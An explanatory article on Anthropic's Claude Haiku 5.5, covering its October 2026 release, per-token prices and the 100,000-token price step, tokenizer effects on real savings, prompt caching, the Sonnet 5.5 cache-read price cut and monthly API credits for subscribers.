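# Claude Haiku 5.5: price, performance and safety of Anthropic's cheapest model

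## What Claude Haiku 5.5 is and how it came to be released

Claude Haiku 5.5 is a small language model released on October 7, 2026 by Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. It takes in text and images and produces text, and it has the lowest price per token of Anthropic's current models. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends it for high-volume work where cost matters: summaries, database queries, sorting messages into categories, and small parts of a coding job delegated by a stronger Claude model. Because it is also Anthropic's fastest model, the company suggests it for live customer support and for operating a web browser.

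### Tokens, requests and the bill

Language models work on tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before the model processes it, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. A dense research paper with charts is about 10,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Models overview* for the older Claude 3 models. The count depends on the tokenizer. Haiku 5.5 has a newer tokenizer than its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, and it produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text, according to the model's documentation, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*.

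Developers use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send it requests containing instructions and any material it should work on. Anthropic charges for both input and output tokens and quotes the prices per million. Throughout the current Claude range, an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and output includes the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Subscribers to the Claude apps pay a monthly fee instead.

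The software developer Simon Willison likes to try out new models by asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, and one of those drawings makes a good worked example. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, sent a request of 27 tokens with the model at its highest effort setting, which controls how much work it puts into an answer. The reply took 5 minutes and 9 seconds and ran to 67,647 tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million of output, the bill was:

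- input: 27 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0000027
- output: 67,647 × $0.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.0338235

The total is 3.3826 cents, almost all of it for output. By contrast, most of the tokens in a request to label a long email with one word are input tokens.

A model's context window is the most tokens it can take into account in one request. Haiku 5.5 has a window of 1 million tokens, enough for somewhat fewer than a hundred of those research papers. Prompts of more than 100,000 tokens fall into a higher price tier.

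### Anthropic's model classes

Anthropic sells four classes of model: Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, in rising order of capability and price. Vetted organizations can also get Fable under the name Mythos, without some of the safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's customer guide, *Claude models explained*, the classes differ in how hard a problem they can reliably handle, and the more capable ones cost more and run slower. They do not specialize by subject. Haiku is the small model, though the guide gives no figures for size. The guide counts Fable among the "larger models", which it describes as having more wisdom, creativity and writing skill than their benchmark scores would suggest.

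In October 2026 the range looked like this:

| Model | Speed | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Slower | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Moderate | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Fast | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Fastest | from $0.10 | from $0.50 |

All four models had the same context window, output limit and knowledge cutoff, so buyers were choosing only on ability, speed and price.

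Fable costs two and a half times as much as Opus, Opus twice as much as Sonnet, and Sonnet twenty times as much as Haiku. The gap between Sonnet and Haiku used to be smaller. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, the documentation for the older model, lists it at $1 and $5 and the Sonnet of that time at $2 and $10, so switching from Sonnet to Haiku only halved the price per token. Switching now cuts the price by 95%, or by 75% if the prompt is longer than 100,000 tokens.

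Willison's pelican would have cost about $1.35 on Opus 5.5 and $3.38 on Fable 5.1 if those models had used the same number of tokens, though they might well have used fewer. In a guide for customers, Anthropic argues that a more capable model is often cheaper per task because it gets most things right in fewer turns and with less reasoning, and it advises starting with the most intelligent model on general sale. The guide's examples are Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, which suggests that it dates from before the October price cut. With a twentyfold price gap, a larger model has to use far fewer tokens to cost less. In *Which Claude model should you build with?*, a post on Anthropic's developer blog from after the release, Osmani (2026) recommends dividing the work, with most of it starting on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 handling the simplest high-volume jobs and the side tasks of larger models.

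### From Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5

Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 on October 15, 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* described it as roughly equal in coding to Sonnet 4, then five months old, at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. The price of Anthropic's cheapest class rose with each release, from $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens for the first Haiku, in the Claude 3 generation, to $0.80 and $4 for Haiku 3.5 and $1 and $5 for Haiku 4.5 (Willison, 2025, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*).

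Anthropic then released no new Haiku for a year. *Model deprecations*, the company's running list of its models, shows six versions of Opus (4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5) and three of Sonnet (4.6, 5 and 5.5) released between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5. In that time Anthropic also withdrew Haiku 3.5, in February 2026, and Claude 3 Haiku, in April, which left Haiku 4.5 as the only Haiku on its API. By the autumn of 2026, Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge of the world was about a year and a half old, and Willison thought the model was "very much showing its age."

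The rest went quickly:

- **September 22, 2026:** Anthropic released Opus 5.5. On the same day OpenAI brought out GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model at a tenth of Haiku 4.5's price.
- **September 28:** Sonnet 5.5 followed.
- **October 7:** Haiku 5.5 became the third model of the 5.5 generation, as Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model*, reported. Up to 100,000 tokens its rates were the same as Luna's.

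Luna probably influenced what Anthropic charged for Haiku 5.5, but a new Haiku was probably already on its way. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Haiku 5.5发布，Anthropic开始撒钱* (2026), treated the release as an answer to Luna. It pointed out that Anthropic needed only 15 days to bring its input price down to Luna's, and it linked the price cuts to Anthropic's approaching stock-market listing. This is a plausible account of the price, since a company can change a price in two weeks and the identical input and output prices are unlikely to be a coincidence. But customers had tested the model before release, which leaves very little time for Anthropic to have conceived and trained it after September 22. Willison also described the release as "previously promised," linking to a post from September 28, the day Sonnet 5.5 came out.

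Anthropic's announcement and documentation both give the release date as October 7. Some coverage gives October 8, mostly because of time zones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*, had published a story by 18:52 UTC on October 7, which was shortly before noon in San Francisco but already October 8 in India and Beijing. The Indian coverage by Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5*, is therefore dated October 8, as is the report from 凤凰网, which was published at 8 a.m. Beijing time. American outlets could also give the later date. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here*, stamped 1:33 a.m. Eastern time on October 8, that Anthropic had announced the model "today", when it was still October 7 in California.

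### Specifications

| | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | 1,000,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| Maximum output | 128,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| Input and output | Text and images in, text out | Text and images in, text out |
| Reliable knowledge cutoff | June 2026 | February 2025 |
| Training data cutoff | June 2026 | July 2025 |
| Reasoning | Adaptive | Manual |
| Effort setting | Yes, default medium | No |
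| Released | October 7, 2026 | October 15, 2025 |
| Retirement no sooner than | October 7, 2027 | October 15, 2026 |

The new tokenizer partly offsets the increases in the first two rows. If the same text comes to 30% more tokens, a window of 1 million tokens holds about as much text as 770,000 did on Haiku 4.5. That is a little under four times the old capacity, rather than five times. Similarly, the longest possible answer has grown by about half, although its limit in tokens has doubled. Willison measured about 25% more tokens on one long prompt, so the exact gain depends on the text.

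A model's knowledge cutoff is the date up to which its training gives it reliable knowledge of the world. For anything later, it needs information in the request or a tool such as web search. Haiku 5.5 was released about four months after its cutoff, compared with eight months for Haiku 4.5.

With "adaptive" reasoning, the model determines when to reason before answering and for how long. On Haiku 4.5, the developer had to switch reasoning on and set a token budget for it.

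Developers cannot always switch from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 just by changing the model name in their code. Anthropic warns that Haiku 5.5 returns an error if a request changes the default value of `temperature`, `top_p` or `top_k`, three settings that control how random the model's choice of words is. Haiku 4.5 accepted other values, at least until Anthropic removed the settings from a new version of its API in late October.

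### Availability and retirement

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, says that users on every plan from Free to Enterprise can select the model in the Claude apps on the web, iOS and Android, and that it is available in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Developers can use it through Anthropic's API or through Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

The earliest date on which Anthropic might retire the model is October 7, 2027. Once it is retired, requests to it will fail. This date may be a poor guide to when retirement will actually happen. Haiku 4.5 reached its earliest retirement date on October 15, 2026, but was still in full service in early December. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 sooner, announcing the retirement on September 30, 2026, about a year after the model's release, and shutting it off on November 30. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring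 any publicly released model. These dates cover only the platforms that Anthropic operates. Customers who use Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages have to check those companies' schedules.

As of December 3, 2026, Haiku 5.5 was still the newest Haiku, but the top of Anthropic's range had changed since its release. On November 9, Anthropic priced the new Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

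## The price per token and the average saving over Haiku 4.5

Haiku 5.5 has two sets of prices, depending on the length of the prompt. The prompt is everything a request sends to the model, including instructions, documents, images, descriptions of tools and any earlier conversation. If the prompt is longer than 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges five times as much per token for both input and output.

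| Price per million tokens | Input | Output | Batch input | Batch output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, prompt up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.25 |
| Haiku 5.5, prompt over 100,000 tokens | $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $1.25 |
| Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $2.50 |

Developers pay half price when they submit requests in a batch and let Anthropic return the answers later. Anthropic gave the same discount on Haiku 4.5, so batch customers save the same percentage over Haiku 4.5 as everyone else. Putting many short requests into one batch does not move them into the higher price tier, because Anthropic prices each request separately. Batch answers can also be longer, up to 300,000 tokens in a beta feature, according to Anthropic.

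These are list prices. Large customers can negotiate discounts, and Amazon and Google set their own prices for the versions they operate. In both tiers, customers can pay 10% more to have Anthropic process their requests only in the United States, an option Haiku 4.5 did not have.

### What happens above 100,000 tokens

The higher prices apply to the whole request, including the first 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* states that "a request over the threshold pays the higher prices". A prompt of exactly 100,000 tokens therefore costs 1 cent, and one more token raises that to 5 cents. A 120,000-token prompt costs 6 cents, whereas it would cost 2 cents if Anthropic charged the higher rate only on the excess, as with income tax brackets. The length of the answer does not count toward the limit, but the answer also becomes five times as expensive once the prompt exceeds the limit.

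Haiku 5.5 is the only current Claude model with this kind of step, which Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Haiku 5.5 vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5*, calls a "price cliff". On Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the price per token is the same for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one. Anthropic also had a price cliff in October 2025, when it charged a premium on every token of a request if the input exceeded 200,000 tokens.

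Cached tokens also count toward the limit. With prompt caching, a developer pays to store repeated input and then pays much less each time a request reuses it. A request that reuses 90,000 stored tokens and adds 20,000 new ones has a prompt of 110,000 tokens, so the developer pays the higher prices for the whole request, including a higher price for the cached tokens.

This is easiest to miss in long conversations, because the software normally resends the whole history with every new message. Suppose the first request in a conversation has 40,000 input tokens and each later request is 10,000 tokens longer than the one before. Without caching, the input for the first seven requests costs 4.9 cents in total. The eighth request is over the limit, and the input for requests eight to fourteen costs 49 cents in total, but Anthropic does not reprice the first seven.

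Conversations also grow faster than on Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*, the new model keeps its reasoning from all earlier turns in the prompt, where it counts as input, while Haiku 4.5 kept only the reasoning from the latest turn. Developers can have the older reasoning removed. Web pages that the model fetches also lengthen the prompt. Anthropic estimates that a large page of technical documentation takes 25,000 tokens, so four such pages would use up the lower tier.

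### Comparison with earlier Haiku prices

Haiku 4.5 cost four times as much per token as the first Haiku. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Haiku 5.5 costs 60% less per token than the first Haiku. For longer prompts, it costs twice as much per token as the first Haiku, but less than Haiku 3.5.

### Why a 90% lower price does not mean a 90% lower bill

Prices per token are directly comparable only if the same text produces the same number of tokens. Haiku 5.5 uses the tokenizer that Anthropic introduced with its 4.7 models, which produces about 30% more tokens from the same text by Anthropic's estimate and about 25% more in Willison's test. Willison called this "a hidden price increase".

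Token counts in Anthropic's price list also indicate the size of the change. The standard text editor tool adds 745 tokens to a request on Claude 4.6 and earlier models, and 974 on Claude 4.7 and later ones, an increase of 31%. The tool that runs terminal commands adds 244 tokens on the older models and 325 on the newer ones, an increase of 33%. If the tool descriptions have not changed, these figures fit Anthropic's estimate slightly better than Willison's, but the savings are about the same with any of these figures.

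The new cost of a text, as a share of the old cost, is the ratio of new to old price per token times the ratio of new to old token count. For short prompts, that is 0.10 × 1.3 = 0.13, a saving of 87%. For long prompts, it is 0.50 × 1.3 = 0.65, a saving of 35%.

| Saving compared with Haiku 4.5 | Prompt up to 100,000 tokens | Prompt over 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | 90% | 50% |
| Same text, with 25% more tokens | 87.5% | 37.5% |
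| Same text, with 30% more tokens | 87% | 35% |

The tokenizer makes little difference to customers with short prompts. It had a larger effect when Anthropic introduced it on Sonnet 5 earlier in 2026 without lowering the standard price. Willison treated that change as effectively a 30% price rise.

Haiku 5.5's new tokenizer raises costs more when it pushes a prompt over the 100,000-token limit. At 30% more tokens, a prompt reaches the limit if it was about 77,000 tokens long on Haiku 4.5. At Willison's ratio, the figure is 80,000. A customer whose prompts were 85,000 tokens long on the old model might expect to save 90% but would save about 35%. Anthropic recommends recounting prompts with the new model. Limits on answer length also need checking, because an answer that just fit within 1,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5 would need about 1,300 on Haiku 5.5.

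In early October, Anthropic's *Pricing* gave a rule of thumb of 0.75 English words per token. By that rule, 100,000 tokens would be 75,000 words, or about 58,000 if the rule applies to the older tokenizer.

Images can increase the token count by much more than 30%. Haiku 4.5 shrank large images to at most 1,568 tokens, while Haiku 5.5 allows up to 4,784. In the migration guide's example, an image of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels takes about 2.5 times as many tokens on the new model. In the lower tier, the customer still saves 75% on that image. In the upper tier, the image costs 25% more than it did on Haiku 4.5, because half the price multiplied by 2.5 is 1.25. About 25 such images fill the lower tier. The extra tokens give the model a more detailed image, but customers who were satisfied with the old resolution could shrink their images before sending them.

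A few changes lower the cost instead. When a request includes tools, Anthropic adds hidden instructions for using them, and the customer pays for those tokens. These instructions normally took 496 tokens on Haiku 4.5 and take 286 on Haiku 5.5. For a short request, this reduction offsets most of the increase caused by the tokenizer. If the developer's own text and tool descriptions came to 1,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5, the total input rises from 1,496 tokens to about 1,586, or 6%.

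### Three requests at the old and new prices

The following examples are calculated from list prices, with no caching or batch discount. Each request has an answer of 1,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5, and both the prompt and the answer have 30% more tokens on Haiku 5.5.

| Prompt on Haiku 4.5 | Prompt on Haiku 5.5 | Cost on Haiku 4.5 | Cost on Haiku 5.5 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 6,500 tokens | 1.00 cent | 0.13 cents | 87% |
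| 90,000 tokens | 117,000 tokens | 9.50 cents | 6.18 cents | 35% |
| 150,000 tokens | 195,000 tokens | 15.50 cents | 10.08 cents | 35% |

On Haiku 5.5, the first request costs $0.00065 for the prompt (6,500 tokens at $0.10 per million) and $0.00065 for the answer (1,300 tokens at $0.50 per million), or $0.0013 in total. A million of these requests would have cost $10,000 on Haiku 4.5 and would now cost $1,300, or $650 with the batch discount.

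The second request was under 100,000 tokens on the old model but is over 100,000 on the new one. If the developer can cut the prompt by 15%, from 117,000 tokens to 100,000, the request costs 83% less (1.07 cents instead of 6.18).

A longer or shorter answer would change the costs in the table but not the savings, if both models wrote the same text. But Haiku 5.5 reasons before answering by default, and customers pay for that reasoning as output, so a customer who ran Haiku 4.5 with reasoning off could save less than the table suggests.

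Anthropic charges for web searches separately from tokens, at $10 per 1,000 searches. That price was the same just before the release of Haiku 5.5 and in mid-November. One search costs 1 cent, as much as 100,000 input tokens in the lower tier. If the 5,000-token request also needed one search, it would cost 2 cents with Haiku 4.5 and 1.13 cents with Haiku 5.5, a saving of about 44%, not counting the text that the search returns.

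### Anthropic's "around 75%" average

News reports of the release gave two different figures for the saving over Haiku 4.5, both from Anthropic. Rijo's headline gave 90%, which is the cut in the price per token for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* (Kanchwala, 2026) gave around 75%, which is Anthropic's estimate of how much less the model costs to run on average.

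Kanchwala also reports Anthropic's explanation of the average, which is that about 90% of requests to Haiku 4.5 had prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and now cost 90% less per token, while the rest cost 50% less. The average already includes the effect of the new tokenizer, so it needs no further 30% reduction. Both Kanchwala and Riley report Anthropic as saying that the model uses "slightly" more tokens per task, although 30% is more than that word suggests. Perhaps Anthropic measured complete tasks, in which the new model may need fewer steps or write shorter answers, but neither report covers this.

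It is possible to work backwards from the 75% to the share of spending that must have moved into the upper tier. Assume that customers send the same text as before and get answers of the same length, that everything takes 30% more tokens, and that the average is over dollars spent. Let *s* be the share of the old spending that went on requests now in the upper tier. The new bill, as a fraction of the old one, is then:

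0.13 × (1 − *s*) + 0.65 × *s* = 0.25

This gives *s* = 0.12 / 0.52, or about 23%. With Willison's ratio of 1.25, it would be 25%. Both percentages rest on the assumptions above, and Anthropic has not confirmed them. If tasks took 50% more tokens on the new model, for example because it reasoned more, the share would be 17%.

A share of 23% is low for the longest tenth of requests. If 10% of requests made up 23% of spending, the average long request cost only 2.7 times as much as the average short one, whereas the 150,000-token request in the table cost more than 15 times as much as the 5,000-token one. Caching is a likely explanation, because most of the prompt in a long conversation comes from the cache, and cached input on Haiku 4.5 cost a tenth of the normal input price. Many of the requests under 100,000 tokens may also have been fairly long. It is unclear whether Anthropic's 90% figure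 is based on old tokens or new ones. If it is based on old tokens, more than 10% of requests are now in the upper tier.

A customer can have the same proportion of short and long requests as Anthropic's average and still save far less than 75%. For example, nine of the 5,000-token requests and one of the 150,000-token requests cost 24.5 cents together on Haiku 4.5 and about 11.2 cents on Haiku 5.5, a saving of 54%. The single long request accounts for 63% of the old bill and 90% of the new one. Customers can therefore predict their saving better from the share of their spending that goes on prompts of more than about 77,000 old tokens than from the number of such prompts. A customer who sends none saves about 87%.

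### Splitting long prompts

The limit applies to each request separately, so a developer can avoid the higher prices by splitting a long document into parts. Aleinikov calculates that summarizing a 150,000-token document in one request costs about 4.7 times as much as summarizing it in two parts. The price difference alone would make it five times as much, but splitting adds some tokens.

The 150,000-token prompt from the table is a harder case, because it comes to 195,000 tokens on Haiku 5.5. Two halves of 97,500 tokens would leave little room for instructions, and if the text happened to produce 34% more tokens instead of 30%, both halves would be over the limit. Three parts of 65,000 tokens are safer. Suppose each part comes with 1,000 tokens of repeated instructions and produces a summary of 1,300 tokens, and a fourth request, with the same instructions, combines the three summaries into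 one:

- **Reading the three parts:** 198,000 tokens of input, 1.98 cents
- **Writing three summaries:** 3,900 tokens of output, 0.20 cents
- **Combining them:** 4,900 tokens of input and 1,300 of output, 0.11 cents

The total is about 2.3 cents, compared with 10.08 cents for a single request and 15.5 cents on Haiku 4.5. Splitting the document into three parts rather than two adds less than a tenth of a cent, so there is little reason to make the parts as large as possible.

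Splitting the document prevents the model from reading it all at once. If a contract defines a term on page 5 and uses it on page 200, the request that contains page 200 may not include the definition. The model also cannot detect a contradiction between two parts unless both summaries include the relevant details. Splitting works well when the pieces are independent, such as customer reviews that each need a label, and then the combining step is unnecessary. For a question whose answer depends on passages far apart in the text, the extra 8 cents may be worth paying. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna is another option for such prompts, since according to Willison its price does not go up until 272,000 tokens.

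## Cheaper cache reads on Sonnet 5.5 and monthly API credits

On the day it released Haiku 5.5, Anthropic also announced that it was halving the price of cache reads on Sonnet 5.5 and giving Max and Team subscribers monthly API credits. The price cut mostly helps customers who run agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a terminal or a web browser.

### How prompt caching works

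A model has to process the whole prompt before it starts answering. For each token it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, which it reuses when processing later tokens. If the next request starts with the same text, the results for that text will be the same, so Anthropic can keep them and skip the computation. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Prompt caching*, the company holds the results in memory with a hash, a short code that changes if any of the text does, and deletes both soon after they expire.

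Only the beginning of a prompt can be reused. A token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so if one word near the top changes, the stored results for everything after that word can't be reused. For caching, tool descriptions always come first, then the developer's general instructions (the system prompt), then the messages of the conversation.

A request with caching goes through these steps:

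1. The developer marks the end of the part that will repeat. An automatic setting puts the mark at the end of the prompt and moves it forward as a conversation grows.
2. The API computes the hash of the prompt up to the mark and looks for a stored entry with the same hash.
3. If there is none, it moves back through the prompt one block at a time and looks for entries from earlier requests. A block is a piece of the prompt such as a message, an image or a tool result. The search covers at most 20 positions per mark.
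4. The API reuses the stored results up to the point of the match and processes the rest of the prompt as usual.
5. When the answer starts, the API stores a new entry that ends at the mark.

The model's answer is the same with or without caching. Two companies never share entries, even if they send identical prompts.

By default, a cache entry lasts five minutes, and each request that reads it restarts the five minutes at no extra charge. The time runs from the start of the request, so it includes the time the model spends answering. If an answer takes four minutes, the next request has to start within about a minute. Willison's most expensive pelican took Haiku 5.5 more than five minutes to draw, long enough for a cached prompt to expire before the model finished. Developers can pay more for a one-hour lifetime, which suits chats where the user may take ten minutes to reply.

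### What breaks a match

The match has to be exact. In Anthropic's example, a long, unchanging set of instructions is followed by a block that contains the current time, and the mark comes after that block. The hash then changes with every request, so the developer pays to store the prompt each time and never reuses it. Putting the mark just before the block with the time fixes this.

Several other things cause a miss:

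- Changing any tool description invalidates the whole cache, because the descriptions come first.
- Turning web search on or off alters the system prompt, which invalidates everything except the tool descriptions.
- Adding or removing an image invalidates the stored messages. A change of the effort setting can do the same.
- Some programming languages, such as Swift and Go, can write the fields of a tool call in a random order, and a different order counts as different text.
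- If a conversation grows by 20 or more blocks between two requests, the earlier entry can fall outside the search. A second mark further back solves this.
- An entry becomes available only when the first answer starts. Ten identical prompts sent at the same moment therefore all miss.

Switching to another model also means starting again, since each model has its own cache.

Anthropic caches prompts on Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 only if they are at least 512 tokens long, and the API returns no error when a prompt is too short. The minimum on Haiku 4.5 was 4,096 tokens, so a customer service system with 2,000 tokens of standing instructions can now cache them by moving to Haiku 5.5.

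Haiku 5.5 also keeps its cache when a user sends a new message, a common situation in which Haiku 4.5 lost part of it. The API dropped Haiku 4.5's earlier reasoning at that point, so any cached messages after that reasoning no longer matched. The API keeps Haiku 5.5's reasoning and charges only the cache read price for most of those extra tokens.

### What caching costs

| Price per million tokens | Ordinary input | Write, 5 minutes | Write, 1 hour | Read |
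|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, prompt up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.20 | $0.01 |
| Haiku 5.5, prompt over 100,000 tokens | $0.50 | $0.625 | $1.00 | $0.05 |
| Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $2.00 | $0.10 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.00 | $0.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $8.00 | $0.20 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $10.00 | $16.00 | $0.20 |

On every model, a five-minute cache write costs 25% more than ordinary input, and a one-hour write costs twice the input price. Cache reads cost a tenth of the input price on both Haiku models, a twentieth on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. Before October 7, reads on Sonnet 5.5 also cost a tenth of the input price. The batch discount applies to cache prices as well.

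A five-minute cache write pays for itself after one reuse of the text, and a one-hour write after two. If a developer asks Sonnet 5.5 ten questions in quick succession about a 50,000-token manual, sending the manual ten times without caching costs $1.00. With caching, one write costs 12.5 cents and nine reads cost 4.5 cents, for a total of 17 cents. On Haiku 5.5, the totals are 5 cents without caching and about 1.1 cents with it.

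Haiku 5.5 customers can underestimate the size of a prompt if they look only at `input_tokens` in the API's usage figures. That field counts only the tokens after the last cache breakpoint, and cache writes and cache reads have separate fields. In an example from Anthropic, a request reads 100,000 tokens from the cache and adds 50 new ones, and `input_tokens` shows 50. That prompt is already in Haiku 5.5's upper price tier, so developers who want to stay in the lower tier have to add up all three fields.

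### Why agents spend so much on cache reads

Agents resend their history as chat software does, but much more often, because each time an agent opens a file or runs a command, it has to send the result to the model in a new request. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the history in Claude Code includes the system prompt, information about the project, and all earlier messages and tool results. If an agent opens a 2,000-token file early in a job, the user pays for those tokens again with every later request.

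With caching, each step reads the old history and writes only what is new. Writes and output therefore grow in proportion to the number of steps, while reads grow roughly with its square. If an agent starts with *S* tokens, adds *a* tokens at each step and takes *n* steps, the total number of tokens it reads from the cache is:

(*n* − 1) × *S* + *a* × (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) / 2

A 40-step agent run might start with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and project files. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history: the model generates 500, and tool results make up the other 1,500. Over the run, the agent reads 39 × 20,000 + 2,000 × 741 = 2,262,000 tokens from the cache and writes 98,000 to it, less than a twentieth as many.

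### The Sonnet 5.5 price cut and the 20% estimate

On October 7, Anthropic lowered the price of a cache read on Sonnet 5.5 from $0.20 to $0.10 per million tokens. It estimated that this makes the model around 20% cheaper on most agentic work. The new price matches that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and 凤凰网 noted that Anthropic had set no time limit on it. It was still in force after the release of Fable 5.2 in November.

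Because the cut halved the price of cache reads, a 20% saving means that they made up 40% of the bill beforehand. Customers can check their own share in the API's usage figures. 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, pointed out in *价格暴降90%，多项测试超GPT-6 Luna！Anthropic最便宜模型来了* that the actual saving depends on how much cached context an application reuses.

For the 40-step run on Sonnet 5.5, the bill looks like this:

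| | Tokens | Cost before October 7 | Cost now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes, $2.50 per million | 98,000 | $0.245 | $0.245 |
| Output, $10 per million | 20,000 | $0.200 | $0.200 |
| Cache reads, $0.20 then $0.10 per million | 2,262,000 | $0.452 | $0.226 |
| Total | | $0.897 | $0.671 |

Cache reads were half of the old bill, so the customer saves a quarter. Without any caching, the run would cost $4.92.

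Longer runs save more:

| Steps | Cost before October 7 | Cost now | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.20 | $0.17 | 13% |
| 20 | $0.39 | $0.32 | 19% |
| 40 | $0.90 | $0.67 | 25% |
| 100 | $3.38 | $2.21 | 35% |

In this example the saving reaches 20% at about 24 steps, a believable length for an ordinary agent task, so Anthropic's estimate seems reasonable. It would be too high for an agent that reasons a lot. If the model wrote 1,500 of the 2,000 new tokens at each step instead of 500, the price cut would lower the cost of the 40-step run from $1.30 to $1.07, a saving of 17%.

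Cheaper cache reads don't lower the cost of a one-off request, because it has no cached text from an earlier request to reuse. A single 20,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer still costs 4.5 cents on Sonnet 5.5, the same as before October 7. Turning on caching would raise that to 5.5 cents, since the customer would pay to write the cache and never read from it.

The cut also makes a cache miss more expensive relative to a hit. Storing a token on Sonnet 5.5 used to cost 12.5 times as much as reading it, and now costs 25 times as much. At step 40 of the example, the agent normally reads 96,000 tokens for just under 1 cent. If it has been idle for more than five minutes, it has to store those tokens again for 24 cents. The extra 23 cents is about what the price cut saves over the entire run.

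One-hour writes would protect against this, but they raise the cost of the 40-step run from $0.67 to $0.82. They are worth the money if a long pause late in the run is likely, for instance because a person has to approve a step. Developers can also combine the two lifetimes by putting the long instructions first and caching them for an hour, while the recent messages expire after five minutes.

Anthropic recommends that Claude Code users choose the model and effort level at the start of a session and save compaction, which replaces the history with a summary, for natural breaks between tasks. Producing the summary is cheap while the cache is still valid, because the model reads the old history from the cache. After a long break, the model has to process the full history again to produce the summary.

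The same 40 steps would cost about 4.5 cents on Haiku 5.5, if the smaller model could do the job in as many steps. The last prompt is 98,000 tokens long, so the run just fits in the lower price tier. A 41st step would bring the prompt to exactly 100,000 tokens, and a 42nd would cost five times as much.

Since the cut, cached tokens on Sonnet 5.5 cost the same as new input tokens on Haiku 5.5, $0.10 per million. If Sonnet 5.5 passes its entire history to Haiku 5.5 for a single question, the customer pays about as much for that input as if Sonnet 5.5 had read it again, because Haiku 5.5 has none of it cached. The customer still saves on output. To save on input too, the developer has to give Haiku 5.5 a short prompt with only the material it needs.

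### Monthly API credits

The second offer is for people who pay for the Claude apps by subscription. The Max plan cost $100 a month for five times the usage of the $20 Pro plan, or $200 for the version with twenty times the usage. Anthropic now adds API credits of the same amount each month:

| Plan in October 2026 | Monthly API credits |
|---|---|
| Max 5x | $100 |
| Max 20x | $200 |
| Team | up to $500, shared by all members |

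The amount for a Team plan depends on its number of seats. Pro subscribers get no credits.

Subscribers have to claim the credits by opening the billing page in the Claude app's settings and linking an API organization, the account that holds a developer's API keys and is billed for their use. Willison found this "pleasantly easy". New Max and Team subscribers have to wait seven days to claim them, according to 凤凰网.

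Subscribers can spend the credits on any current Claude model. They cover direct API requests, batches, the test page in Anthropic's developer console, and Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent. They also cover Claude use in another company's tool if the subscriber gives the tool an API key from the linked organization. The credits do not apply to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, or to usage in the Claude apps beyond the plan's limits.

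Credits do not pay for ordinary interactive sessions in Claude Code. But according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, they do cover two other uses when the subscriber runs them with an API key from the linked organization: `claude -p`, which runs Claude Code from a script, and the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

Unused credits expire at the end of each billing cycle, whereas credits that a customer buys last a year. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* explains that the API uses up the monthly credits first and then any purchased ones. What happens after that depends on the account:

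- If the customer pays in advance, requests stop until they buy more credits.
- If the customer has turned on auto-reload, Anthropic charges their card for more credits whenever the balance falls below a level they have chosen.
- Organizations that pay by invoice get a bill for the rest.

Willison recommends that anyone who plans to use up the free credits leave auto-reload off, so the worst outcome is a program that stops working rather than a large bill.

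### Changes since October

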